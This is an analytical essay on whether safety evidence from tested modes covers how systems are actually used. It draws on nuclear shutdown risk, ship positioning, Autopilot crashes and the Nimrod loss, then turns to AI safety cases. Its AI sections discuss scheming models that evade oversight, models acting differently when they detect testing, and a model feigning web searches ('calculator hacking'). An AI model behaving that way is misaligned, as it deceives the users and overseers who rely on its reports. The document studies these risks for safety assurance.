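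The comparison changes again if the measure is harm to people. Chu and Pratt estimated that the long-term radiation dose to the public was about the same for accidents in mid-loop and at full power, because the containment would probably be open in mid-loop. Their estimate for early health effects was over a hundred times lower in mid-loop, because the radioactive isotopes that cause most of them would have largely decayed. Mid-loop took up about 7% of the year and accounted for 11% of core damage from internal faults, roughly half of the long-term dose and less than 1% of early health effects.

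A study for the NRC looked at one shutdown state at Grand Gulf in Mississippi that was roughly equivalent to cold shutdown during refuelling. The average risk in that state was slightly greater than in full-power operation. The analysts concluded that full-power results did not fully describe the plant's risk.

These estimates are sensitive to assumptions about how operators respond. Two studies based on the Zion plant in Illinois estimated the rate of core damage during shutdown at 1.8 and 5.2 in 100,000 a year, although the second mostly reused the first one's method. In both, operators' failure to respond correctly was a leading contributor, and nobody has good data on how often operators fail in situations that almost never happen. IPSN also warned that totals depend too much on a study's scope, methods and data to support safety comparisons between plants.

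Actual events are a partial check on estimates of shutdown risk. NRC (2000), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, reports that numerous events during shutdown each had an estimated chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. These are not yearly rates, because they assume the event has already happened, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that shutdown risk is negligible.

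A current industry-wide figure for shutdown's share of risk is hard to find. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, a newer reactor design, gives a core damage rate of 0.07 in 100,000 a year over all reactor states, excluding earthquakes. That total includes shutdown, which the early studies omitted, but shutdown's share can't be calculated from the total alone. Common methods have also been slow to develop. Wakefield (2018), in *2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"*, reported that US engineering societies had been developing a standard for these assessments for more than a decade.

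### What a run of successful tests can establish

Reactor analysts build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. Developers of software, including AI models, often have no component failure rates to work from, so they test the whole system instead. They then need to know whether results from the tested modes apply to the practised ones.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

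*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean run of 3,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This does not mean that the rate is 0.001. It could be zero, but the tests cannot establish a lower figure with this confidence.

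The bound applies to use that resembles the tests. An operational profile is the set of proportions in which different kinds of demand or situation occur. If a mode makes up a share *t*ₘ of tests and *u*ₘ of use, and fails at a rate *p*ₘ, then the failure rate in use is

Σ *u*ₘ*p*ₘ = Σ (*u*ₘ/*t*ₘ) *t*ₘ*p*ₘ ≤ *K* Σ *t*ₘ*p*ₘ,

where *K* is the largest value of *u*ₘ/*t*ₘ for any mode. The last sum is the failure rate under the test profile, which is at most 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The bound for actual use is therefore 3*K*/*n*.

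Suppose one mode accounts for 1% of the 3,000 tests but 40% of use. *K* is then 40, and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.04. Counting the tests gives the same result, because only 30 were in that mode and its failure rate could be as high as 3/30, or 0.1. With 40% of use in that mode, the overall failure rate could be 0.04.

In a million uses, a failure rate of 0.04 would mean 40,000 failures, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.001. To restore the bound of 0.001 without changing the mix of tests, the developer would need 120,000 clean tests. Giving the mode 40% of the original 3,000 tests would achieve the same bound without increasing the total.

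If a mode has no tests, *K* is infinite and the formula gives no bound. The system might fail every time in that mode, so the developer can claim only that failures there cannot exceed the mode's share of use, however much they test other modes.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. The true rate reaches 0.04 only if all the failures occur in the lightly tested mode. If failures were spread evenly across modes, the rate would barely change with the profile. But a developer usually cannot know in advance how failures are distributed, because the lightly tested mode has the least evidence.

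### When the same mode behaves differently in use

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. Running 3,000 slight variations of one question may provide little more evidence than running it once.
- Whoever checks the results notices every failure.
- The developer knows the shares of tests and use, at least approximately.
- Each mode fails at the same rate in use as it did in testing.

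The last assumption matters most because a developer can correct for a different mix of modes but not for an unknown change in how often a mode fails. If a mode fails *c* times as often in use as in testing, its ratio *u*ₘ/*t*ₘ must be multiplied by *c*. In the example, *c* = 5 for the lightly tested mode would raise the bound from 0.04 to 0.2.

One common reason for a difference is that the mode is defined too broadly. At Surry, "mid-loop operation" covered both the dangerous first days of an outage and the much safer period a month later, so results from the later period would be of little use for estimating risk in the first days. An AI model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

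The settings used to run a model can matter too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the right one a stated proportion of the time. Developers first calibrate the method on sample questions. The paper explains that if they then change how the model produces its answers, the guarantee may no longer hold, even if users ask exactly the same kinds of question. A developer who compared only the tasks in testing and use would see no change in the profile.

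The demands themselves can change over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the vocabulary, topics and meaning of text shift systematically over time, and that language models perform best on text written close to the period of their training data. Recent scores therefore predict future performance better than an average over all past scores. Even assuming that the next score would equal the last one gave better predictions than the average.

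### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model that handles a billion requests can produce many harmful answers even if its failure rate is too low for ordinary tests to detect. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. They study the probability that each query produces a particular harmful behaviour, even if the model usually answers it safely.

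Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Asking each query once would probably produce no such instructions. But the highest probability in a sample of queries tends to rise as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises predictably enough to extrapolate. Their forecasts worked for samples up to 1,000 times larger, such as from 1,000 queries to a million.

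This addresses the number of queries but not their mix. Extrapolating from chat queries to any number of them gives no information about a mode in which the model runs programs on someone's computer.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested what happens when the mix of prompts changes. The researchers trained a small language model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. They made forecasts from 44 mild prompts and checked them against almost 900 prompts of other kinds. Before the training, the change in prompts made the forecasts worse in nine of ten runs. The training reduced the forecast error in every run, with or without the change. However, the researchers had trained the model on samples of the prompts they expected in deployment, so the result does not cover an unforeseen change.

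### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The largest of these tests used real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), working at OpenAI, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the final response and had a new model write its own. Another model then graded the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the rate of misbehaviour in this simulation as their forecast for the new model after release.

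This keeps *K* in the transfer bound close to 1, because the tests come from actual use in roughly the right proportions. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates, but those predictions included a change made to the method after the model's release.

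The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where both methods applied, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

However, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation for GPT-5.4, because many rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. It came closer than the simpler forecast in 8 of those 11 categories.

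The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find out why, the researchers separated two sources of error: changes in conversations from the old model to the new one, and differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools responded. The second source caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the mix of conversations had changed little between releases, and the assumption that a mode behaves the same way in testing and in use was the one that failed.

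The researchers repeated the check with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest increase given how much older the conversations were. This suggests that the worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic when old and new use both consist mostly of ordinary chat.

Extending that reassurance to other kinds of use would be risky. The main experiments left out business accounts, employees' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and OpenAI's developer API, so their results put no bound on the risk from these uses. Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained after this filtering.

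The researchers examined one of the missing modes separately, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. This was harder because the agent's actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, the relevant code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The sample included only work for which they had a complete copy of the code, so it is less certain how realistic the simulation would be for other agent tasks.

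### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Even a perfect simulation is limited by its sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. If no failure appeared, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million, or 30 times the true rate. A product with 10 million conversations a day would have about one such failure a day.

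Developers could improve on this by testing more of the conversations in which they expect trouble, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a risky mode makes up 1% of use. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 30 from that mode. If a developer instead drew half of the 3,000 from that mode and saw no failures, the upper bound on the mode's failure rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.002.

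This works only if the developer can identify the risky mode and has examples of it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. For instance, if a new model is the first that can send payments, old conversations may never lead it to try, so even a weighted sample could miss failures in the new mode.

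## How the gap is found and closed

A team that finds staff routinely running a system outside its safety analysis can analyse the practised mode, restrict practice to the analysed mode, or change the equipment.

In the invented cooling tank example, analysis has already shown that loading hot material after four days is unsafe if a pump fails. Managers could enforce the ten-day wait that the analysts assumed, which would delay each load by up to six days. Or the owner could buy a third pump and cooler, so that two would still be running after a failure and the water would settle at 47°C.

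A combination may be cheaper. One pump can hold the water at 60°C with a load of 6 MW. If the heat falls smoothly between the two known points, the material's heat output drops to 6 MW about seven days after use. The owner could therefore wait seven days and save three days per load without buying anything. That rule would leave no margin, so it would also need a limit on the river temperature.

| Remedy | Who decides | Evidence needed | Main cost |
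|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the practised mode | The owner's engineers, and the regulator for larger changes | A calculation or test of the mode as staff run it, with failures included | Engineering time, and the risk of a bad answer |
| Restrict practice | Whoever sets the operating limits, usually managers or designers | Records showing that use stays inside the limit | Lost time, output or convenience |
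| Change the equipment | The owner, often with a regulator or certifier | Tests of the new equipment in the practised mode | Purchase, downtime and new ways to fail |

### Analysing the practised mode at nuclear plants

10 CFR 50.59, a rule that dates from 1962, lets US plant owners make many changes without asking the regulator first. NRC (1997), a staff paper, describes the rule as a threshold for deciding when an owner needs prior approval, not as a test of whether a change is safe.

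Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an owner needs a licence amendment before making a change that would alter the technical specifications. Otherwise, the owner's engineers ask eight questions. Would the change:

1. Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent?
2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. Make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse?
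4. Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. Create the possibility of a new type of accident?
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a result nobody has evaluated?
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
8. Depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis?

If the answer to any question is yes, the owner needs an amendment. If the tank were a nuclear plant, an engineer proposing to load after four days would probably answer yes to the sixth question, because a single pump failure would now push the water past its limit.

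The rule also covers "tests or experiments", whose definition includes any use of equipment inconsistent with the analyses in the safety report. A routine practice could meet that definition even if nobody on site thinks of it as an experiment. But nobody asks the eight questions until someone notices the practice and proposes it as a change, so no review begins if a night shift starts loading early without changing the written procedure.

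Small changes can also add up. Engineers compare each proposal with the safety report as it stands after earlier changes, so the baseline moves. Ten changes that each raised an accident's frequency by 5% would together raise it by 63%, even if each one counted as minimal.

Owners must write down why each change did not need an amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. They keep records of equipment changes until the licence ends but need to keep records of procedure changes for only five years, so an investigator tracing a refuelling practice that began a decade ago may find that the owner has thrown the evaluation away.

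A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), requires owners to keep the safety report current. It took effect in July 1980, although NRC's *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports (FSARs)* (1980) allowed the owners of a group of older reactors to wait until the agency had finished re-examining those reactors. Millstone 1 was in that group. eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* now requires an update every year or within six months of each refuelling outage, with no more than 24 months between updates. Each update must include the effects of all changes to the plant or procedures described in the report, and any new safety analyses.

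A company officer certifies that the update accurately presents those changes, but does not have to certify that anyone has compared the report with what workers do. That comparison requires a separate audit, such as the NRC's 1996 refuelling survey, which found potential conflicts at 15 reactors while both rules were in force. The survey is good evidence that auditing finds gaps, but it provides little evidence of how many gaps the rules had already prevented.

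Millstone prompted the NRC to review its change-control process, and the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* explains that the agency decided the rule needed more clarity and consistency. The NRC revised the rule in 1999. A second survey by the same method would be needed to show that the revision worked.

Risk studies can also reveal an unanalysed mode, but the rules do not require them to cover every mode at first. Under 50.71(h), the holder of a combined construction and operating licence must have a probabilistic risk assessment before first loading fuel. This assessment has to cover only modes for which the NRC has endorsed a standard. The holder must extend it to every mode by the time they apply to renew the licence, which could be decades later.

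Newer rules would let owners rely more on these studies. For reactors under the optional Part 53 framework, CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports* includes a test of whether a change would make an event sequence newly significant to risk. Power Magazine reports that the NRC's July 2026 proposal would let other owners use estimates of core damage frequency, along with safety margins and layers of protection, to show that an increase is minimal. This could save much effort on trivial changes, but a wrong "emergency" label would distort the estimates.

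### Keeping ships in the configuration they tested

Some ships use dynamic positioning to hold position without an anchor. A computer compares the ship's position with its target and adjusts the thrusters to correct for wind and current. Crews rely on this for drilling and for supporting divers, and losing it can be deadly. In 2012 the diving ship Bibby Topaz drifted off position in the North Sea and severed the line that carried a diver's breathing gas. He survived more than half an hour without it.

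The International Maritime Organization's guidelines, revised in 2017, sort these ships into three classes. A class 2 ship should hold position after any single failure of an active component, such as a generator or thruster. A class 3 ship should also hold position after a fire or flood in any one compartment. To show this, engineers carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. The crew then checks the analysis at sea by switching equipment off.

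Those trials cover the ship as the crew set it up that day. The most important setting is often the bus tie, a switch that joins the two halves of the ship's electrical network. With the tie open, the ship loses half its thrusters if a severe fault occurs on one side, and the other half can hold position. With it closed, the generators share the load, so the crew can run fewer of them, which saves fuel and reduces wear. But the same fault can black out the whole ship unless protective switches separate the two halves in time. If the engineers tested the ship with the tie open and the crew works with it closed, the certificate doesn't cover the way the crew operates the ship.

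The remedy here is to restrict practice. The Marine Technology Society, a professional body, recommends that operators define a critical activity mode, the configuration that best tolerates faults, and use it when losing position could hurt someone. Operators also write activity-specific operating guidelines for each job. These set out the required equipment, the limits on weather and position, and what the crew must do as conditions worsen, up to stopping work. The ship's operator and its client agree on the guidelines beforehand, using evidence from the failure analysis and trials. Following them uses more fuel, and the crew spends more hours waiting for better weather.

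On class 2 and class 3 ships, the positioning computer provides a further check. It continually calculates whether the ship could still hold position in the present conditions after its worst single failure, much as grid operators apply the N−1 rule. The result depends on which failures the software includes. If a closed tie allows a fault that takes out every thruster, but the software only accounts for losing half of them, the computer can indicate that the ship would hold position when it would not.

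The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) collects reports of lost position and near misses and publishes yearly reviews. These help crews learn how failures start, but ships report voluntarily, and incident counts do not include the hours ships spent with the tie open or closed. For example, if ships ran with the tie closed three-quarters of the time, 20 incidents with it closed and 10 with it open would mean that closed running had fewer incidents per hour. The case for the guidelines therefore rests mainly on strong engineering reasoning rather than a measured fall in incidents.

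### Declaring and enforcing the limits of automated driving

Carmakers call the analysed mode of an automated system its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they designed it to work. A domain might include motorways in dry weather and exclude streets with traffic lights. A carmaker can declare the domain by writing it in the manual, and can enforce it by building the car so that the system will not run outside it.

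Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, which the industry calls Level 2 automation. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. Tesla's manual recommended the steering function for limited-access roads, where no truck would cross. The NTSB found that the driver had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design had allowed him to use it in ways the company's own guidance advised against.

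In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, a driver also died when his Model 3 hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, on another Florida highway with side entrances, about ten seconds after he had switched Autopilot on. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict where the system worked among the contributing causes.

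Tesla argued that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. This argument has some merit, since a driver can see roadworks that a map does not show, and a system that refuses to start on a quiet, straight road is less useful. But it depends on the driver being attentive, and driver inattention contributed to both crashes. General Motors had also shown by 2017 that a Level 2 system could enforce a domain, with Super Cruise, which ran only on divided highways that the company had mapped.

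Some forms of enforcement are stronger than a warning in the manual but weaker than a refusal to start. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million US cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more alerts and checks on the driver. The following April, the agency opened an inquiry into whether this was enough, partly because cars with the update had crashed. Those crashes are a reason to prefer a limit that the driver can't ignore, although they don't show that the update had no effect, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash.

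International rules are stricter for systems that drive without constant supervision. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, lets an automated lane-keeping system start only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation under which makers of self-driving systems would have to present a safety case and monitor performance in service. US federal safety standards have not required driver-assistance systems to stay inside a declared domain, so NHTSA has relied on investigations and recalls.

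A working geographic limit closes part of the gap because the system cannot run on roads outside it. Rain, glare and roadworks are harder to exclude because the car has to detect that it has left its operating domain, and it may need the same sensors that the bad conditions have impaired.

### Changing the equipment

Changing the equipment makes sense when staff have good reason to keep a practice. The nuclear plant that built a separate two-train cooling system could keep moving full cores into its pool. A ship's owner who wants to run with the bus tie closed can fit faster protection that isolates a fault before it spreads.

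That protection then becomes part of the safety argument. Suppose a severe electrical fault happens once in ten years, and the protection fails to separate the two halves one time in fifty. The ship would black out about once in 500 years. If a wrong setting stopped the protection from ever working, the ship would black out about once in ten years. The crew would see no difference between those two ships until the fault happened. The most convincing test is a real short circuit, which owners are understandably reluctant to try on an expensive switchboard.

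New equipment can also open a gap. Engineers twice added equipment to the RAF's Nimrod to support new uses, and both additions brought fuel and hot metal closer together.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod patrol aircraft entered service in 1969 with a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot compressed air from one engine to another. According to JPT, an oil industry magazine that covered the accident, this let crews shut engines down in flight and restart them. In about 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling pack that used the same hot air. A post in *Nimrod Airworthiness*, a thread on a pilots' forum, explains that the duct then had to be hot whenever the pack was running, which exposed the fuel system to the hot duct for longer. In about 1989, the company fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment.

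On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after taking fuel from a tanker. The summary of Charles Haddon-Cave's review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a dry bay, a space beside a tank that should hold no fuel. A duct running through the bay ignited the fuel. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the fire began in a place that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

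The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The contractor, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, an MOD project team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The hazard log listed the danger that killed the crew as Hazard H73. BAE left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way. The project team signed the work off without reading it carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of BAE's reports.

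The project team then had to settle the hazards that BAE had left open, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". A BBC report of the inquest, reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, describes an August 2004 meeting that rated an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". That judgement reflected a wider assumption, which Haddon-Cave found among many of those involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

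The analysts also seem to have made assumptions about how crews ran the aircraft. A forum poster named Ed, writing as one of the aircrew, complained that engineers had guessed how and when crews operated systems, and had in places relied on fire suppressants that did not exist. An anonymous post is weak evidence by itself, but Haddon-Cave separately found that the project team had failed to involve operators adequately in BAE's work.

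Use of the aircraft had changed a good deal over those 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, lists heavy flying over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq among the steps that led to the loss. The aircraft were also old, and their replacement was late. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, reports that a 1998 airworthiness team warned of growing demands on shrinking resources, and that officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level, emotive comment". Nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks in the years that followed.

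So the 30-year record came partly from a different operational profile. Flights in the 1970s, before the cooling pack and the refuelling equipment were fitted, provided no evidence about a hot duct beside an overflowing tank. Later flights that did not include refuelling in the air provided little evidence about its safety.

The faults in practice were the failure to watch for leaks and the heavier demands on an ageing fleet. The crews' use of air-to-air refuelling was not a fault, because they were using approved equipment for its purpose, and following procedures more strictly would not have saved them. The design flaws came first, and the worst faults after those were in the analysis. The analysts misjudged air-to-air refuelling even though it was already part of the aircraft's work when they wrote the safety case, so the gap did not come from a later change in practice.

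The ministry afterwards stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air, as it confirmed in its response to the review, and according to the *Nimrod Airworthiness* thread it also stopped using the hot duct in flight. It also had the analysis redone. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* gives the cost of the original safety case as more than £400,000, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts consultancy fees for the second at over £3 million. The refuelling restriction took effect much faster than a new study could, but it reduced how long an aircraft could stay on patrol.

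### Leveson's criticism and the reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages this kind of failure. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and interpret ambiguous evidence as support. A reviewer then receives a persuasive document and has to imagine what it leaves out. Leveson recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also notes that there was little published evidence that safety cases work.

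Nimrod fits her account well. Human Factors 101 notes that the review called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise. The analysts searched out old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for reasons it might not be.

On its safety guidance site, the MOD defends written safety cases mostly as a form of record-keeping. It says they preserve decisions when staff leave, carry weight in court and make later changes easier to manage. These benefits are real, but a safety case built on a biased argument can provide all of them.

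Tim Kelly, who developed much of the notation for safety arguments, gives a better answer in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). He describes several kinds of bad safety case, including ones that people write to excuse a finished design and ones that sit unread on a shelf. On this view, the fault lies in poor practice. Haddon-Cave's recommendations support this view. He called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", yet he wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, bring them in-house, make them more focused and rename them "Risk Cases".

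Defenders can add that confirmation bias also occurs without safety cases. Millstone's analysts worked under a prescriptive US system and still tested the wrong mode. An explicit claim at least gives critics something to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have built this into a method called Assurance 2.0, in which authors record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and must resolve each one.

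The reply works only if a critic with enough time and authority reads the document, and on Nimrod the people with that job did not. Neither side has a controlled comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases. Leveson still seems right about the incentive, and her remedy does not require abandoning safety cases, because a regulator could require one and also pay a separate team to look for flaws in it.

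### Testing the safety case against operating data

Operating data can contradict a safety case before a reviewer does. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

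At the cooling tank, water temperature would be a poor indicator because it is a comfortable 47°C even in the unsafe mode. The age of the material at loading would be a much better one. Staff could log it at each loading against a ten-day threshold, and the first early load would show that an assumption had failed.

Indicators can also test assumptions about how often staff use a mode. Suppose the analysts class early loading as an emergency that happens once in forty years, and staff do it twice in the first three years. If the estimate were right and the events independent, the chance of two or more in that time would be about 0.3%, so the owner would not need decades of data to know that the label was wrong. A similar count of full-core offloads at Millstone would have taken an engineer an afternoon with the outage logs.

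Useful indicators for Nimrod would have been fuel leaks per thousand flying hours and the number of refuellings each month. British guidance for ageing aircraft now recommends something similar. AAPWG, a working group on the subject, advises analysts to use maintenance data, condition surveys and even anecdotes when estimating how likely a hazard is.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) that engineers identify the weakest assumptions in the safety argument, monitor data that bears on them, analyse how the data affects their confidence, and change the system or the safety case in response. Software would link each claim to its data, so that engineers could trace a bad reading directly to the parts of the argument that depend on it.

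So far, the work on such indicators is mostly guidance and worked examples. A company's published list of indicators does not show that they reduce the gap. Testing that would mean comparing fleets or plants that use such indicators with others that do not, and independently auditing practice at both.

Indicators also can't catch every gap, because engineers choose them for the assumptions they have thought of. Engineers can partly address this by measuring how long a system spends in states that match none of the analysed modes. At the tank, they would log the load, the pumps available, the river temperature and the staff on shift, and flag every combination that the safety case does not cover. They would then know to check whether each flagged combination was dangerous.

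## What AI safety cases include in their scope

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. AI models also have operating modes. During training, a model may run code in a closed test environment. Staff may then give it access to the company's software and messages (internal deployment), and the company may release it to customers (external deployment). The tools, users and oversight differ between modes, so evidence from one may not cover another.

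Early proposals were broad enough to include all of these. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing the system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By this definition, an employee who sets a model to work on the company's code is deploying it. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic aims for an argument about "a given application in a given environment", ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system.

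Much of the later work focused on release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise developers for concluding that a model is safe to deploy because tests of the finished model found no serious problem. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they base their argument for safety on engineering decisions made throughout development. A safety case that starts at release also leaves out training, when a frontier model may already be running programs and using tools.

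### Three arguments and the conditions they rely on

An inability argument claims that the model cannot do a particular harmful thing. The evidence is usually tests in which skilled people try to get the model to do it and fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model may have a dangerous ability but claims that people cannot use it to cause harm. The developer might train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban accounts that keep making such requests. Testers then act as malicious users to check these safeguards. In a variant called a control argument, the model itself is the suspected attacker, and monitoring and restrictions must stop it.

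An alignment argument claims that the model does not pursue harmful aims, even when it could. Evidence can come from the model's training, its behaviour in tests and in use, and research into its internal workings. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, Anthropic committed to developing an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

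Each argument relies on different conditions:

| Condition | Inability | Safeguards | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | No further training has added the ability | Further training has not weakened refusals | Further training has not changed the model's aims |
| Tools | Testers gave the model tools as good as those in use | Filters cover every tool and channel | Good behaviour carries over to new tools |
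| Access | Nobody can retrain the model to add the ability | All requests pass through the safeguards | Nobody can retrain the model to behave badly |
| Users | Testers were as skilled as the most capable users | Attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers | Users' tasks resemble those in the tests |
| Monitoring | Someone watches for growth in ability | Staff detect and stop repeated attempts | Staff can find failures too rare to appear in tests |
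| Duration | Until a better method of using the model appears | Until attackers find a new way through | Until the model or its work changes substantially |

Suppose a developer tests a model without internet access and finds that it cannot carry out a cyberattack. Engineers later connect it to the internet and a library of hacking tools. The model version is the same and the test report is still accurate, but the inability argument no longer covers the mode in use.

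Feakins and colleagues criticise one template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The omission also affects scope, because an author who explains why the tests support the claim has to say which tools and users the tests represent. Readers can then compare those with the tools and users in practice.

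Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve, leaving developers to rely on safeguards or alignment. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reached the "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also required safeguards during development, regardless of its deployment plans. The modes that need protection therefore depend on the model's test results, and if the tests underestimate its ability, the development mode could have too little protection.

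### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims against its developer's wishes. They claimed that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm this way, so they did not have to prove that it had no such aims.

The argument has a simple logical form. Let *H* mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, *S* that it is as good at stealth as the best humans, and *A* that it has at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about what it is and the setting in which it is running. The researchers argue that:

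1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. The model lacks *S*, or it lacks *A*.
3. Therefore the model lacks *H*.

The evidence for the second step came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests measured whether a model could reason about oversight and get around it. The situational awareness tests measured whether it could use facts about itself and its environment to reach a goal. All of them used substitute tasks in constructed settings, so the results apply to the company's real systems only if those systems demand at least as much skill as the tests do.

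DeepMind's published claim had no separate expiry date, but the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which describes the model and its test results, implies that the claim lasts until the next regular round of tests. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level of ability that it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the threshold, the result also has to cover future models, because the company assumes that any it develops before the next round will stay below the dangerous level too.

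Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 100, the alert is at 80 and the tests take place every six months. If a model scores just under 80, the assumption holds as long as the score rises by less than 20 points before the next round. A fixed interval therefore relies on an accurate forecast of how fast the ability will grow. Growth of 3 points a month would take the score to about 98 by the next round, but growth of 4 points a month would take it to about 104.

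### What the external reviewers found

A six-person team led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months reviewing the case and published its findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The team praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing the tests. Most of their concerns about scope came from what the published case left undefined.

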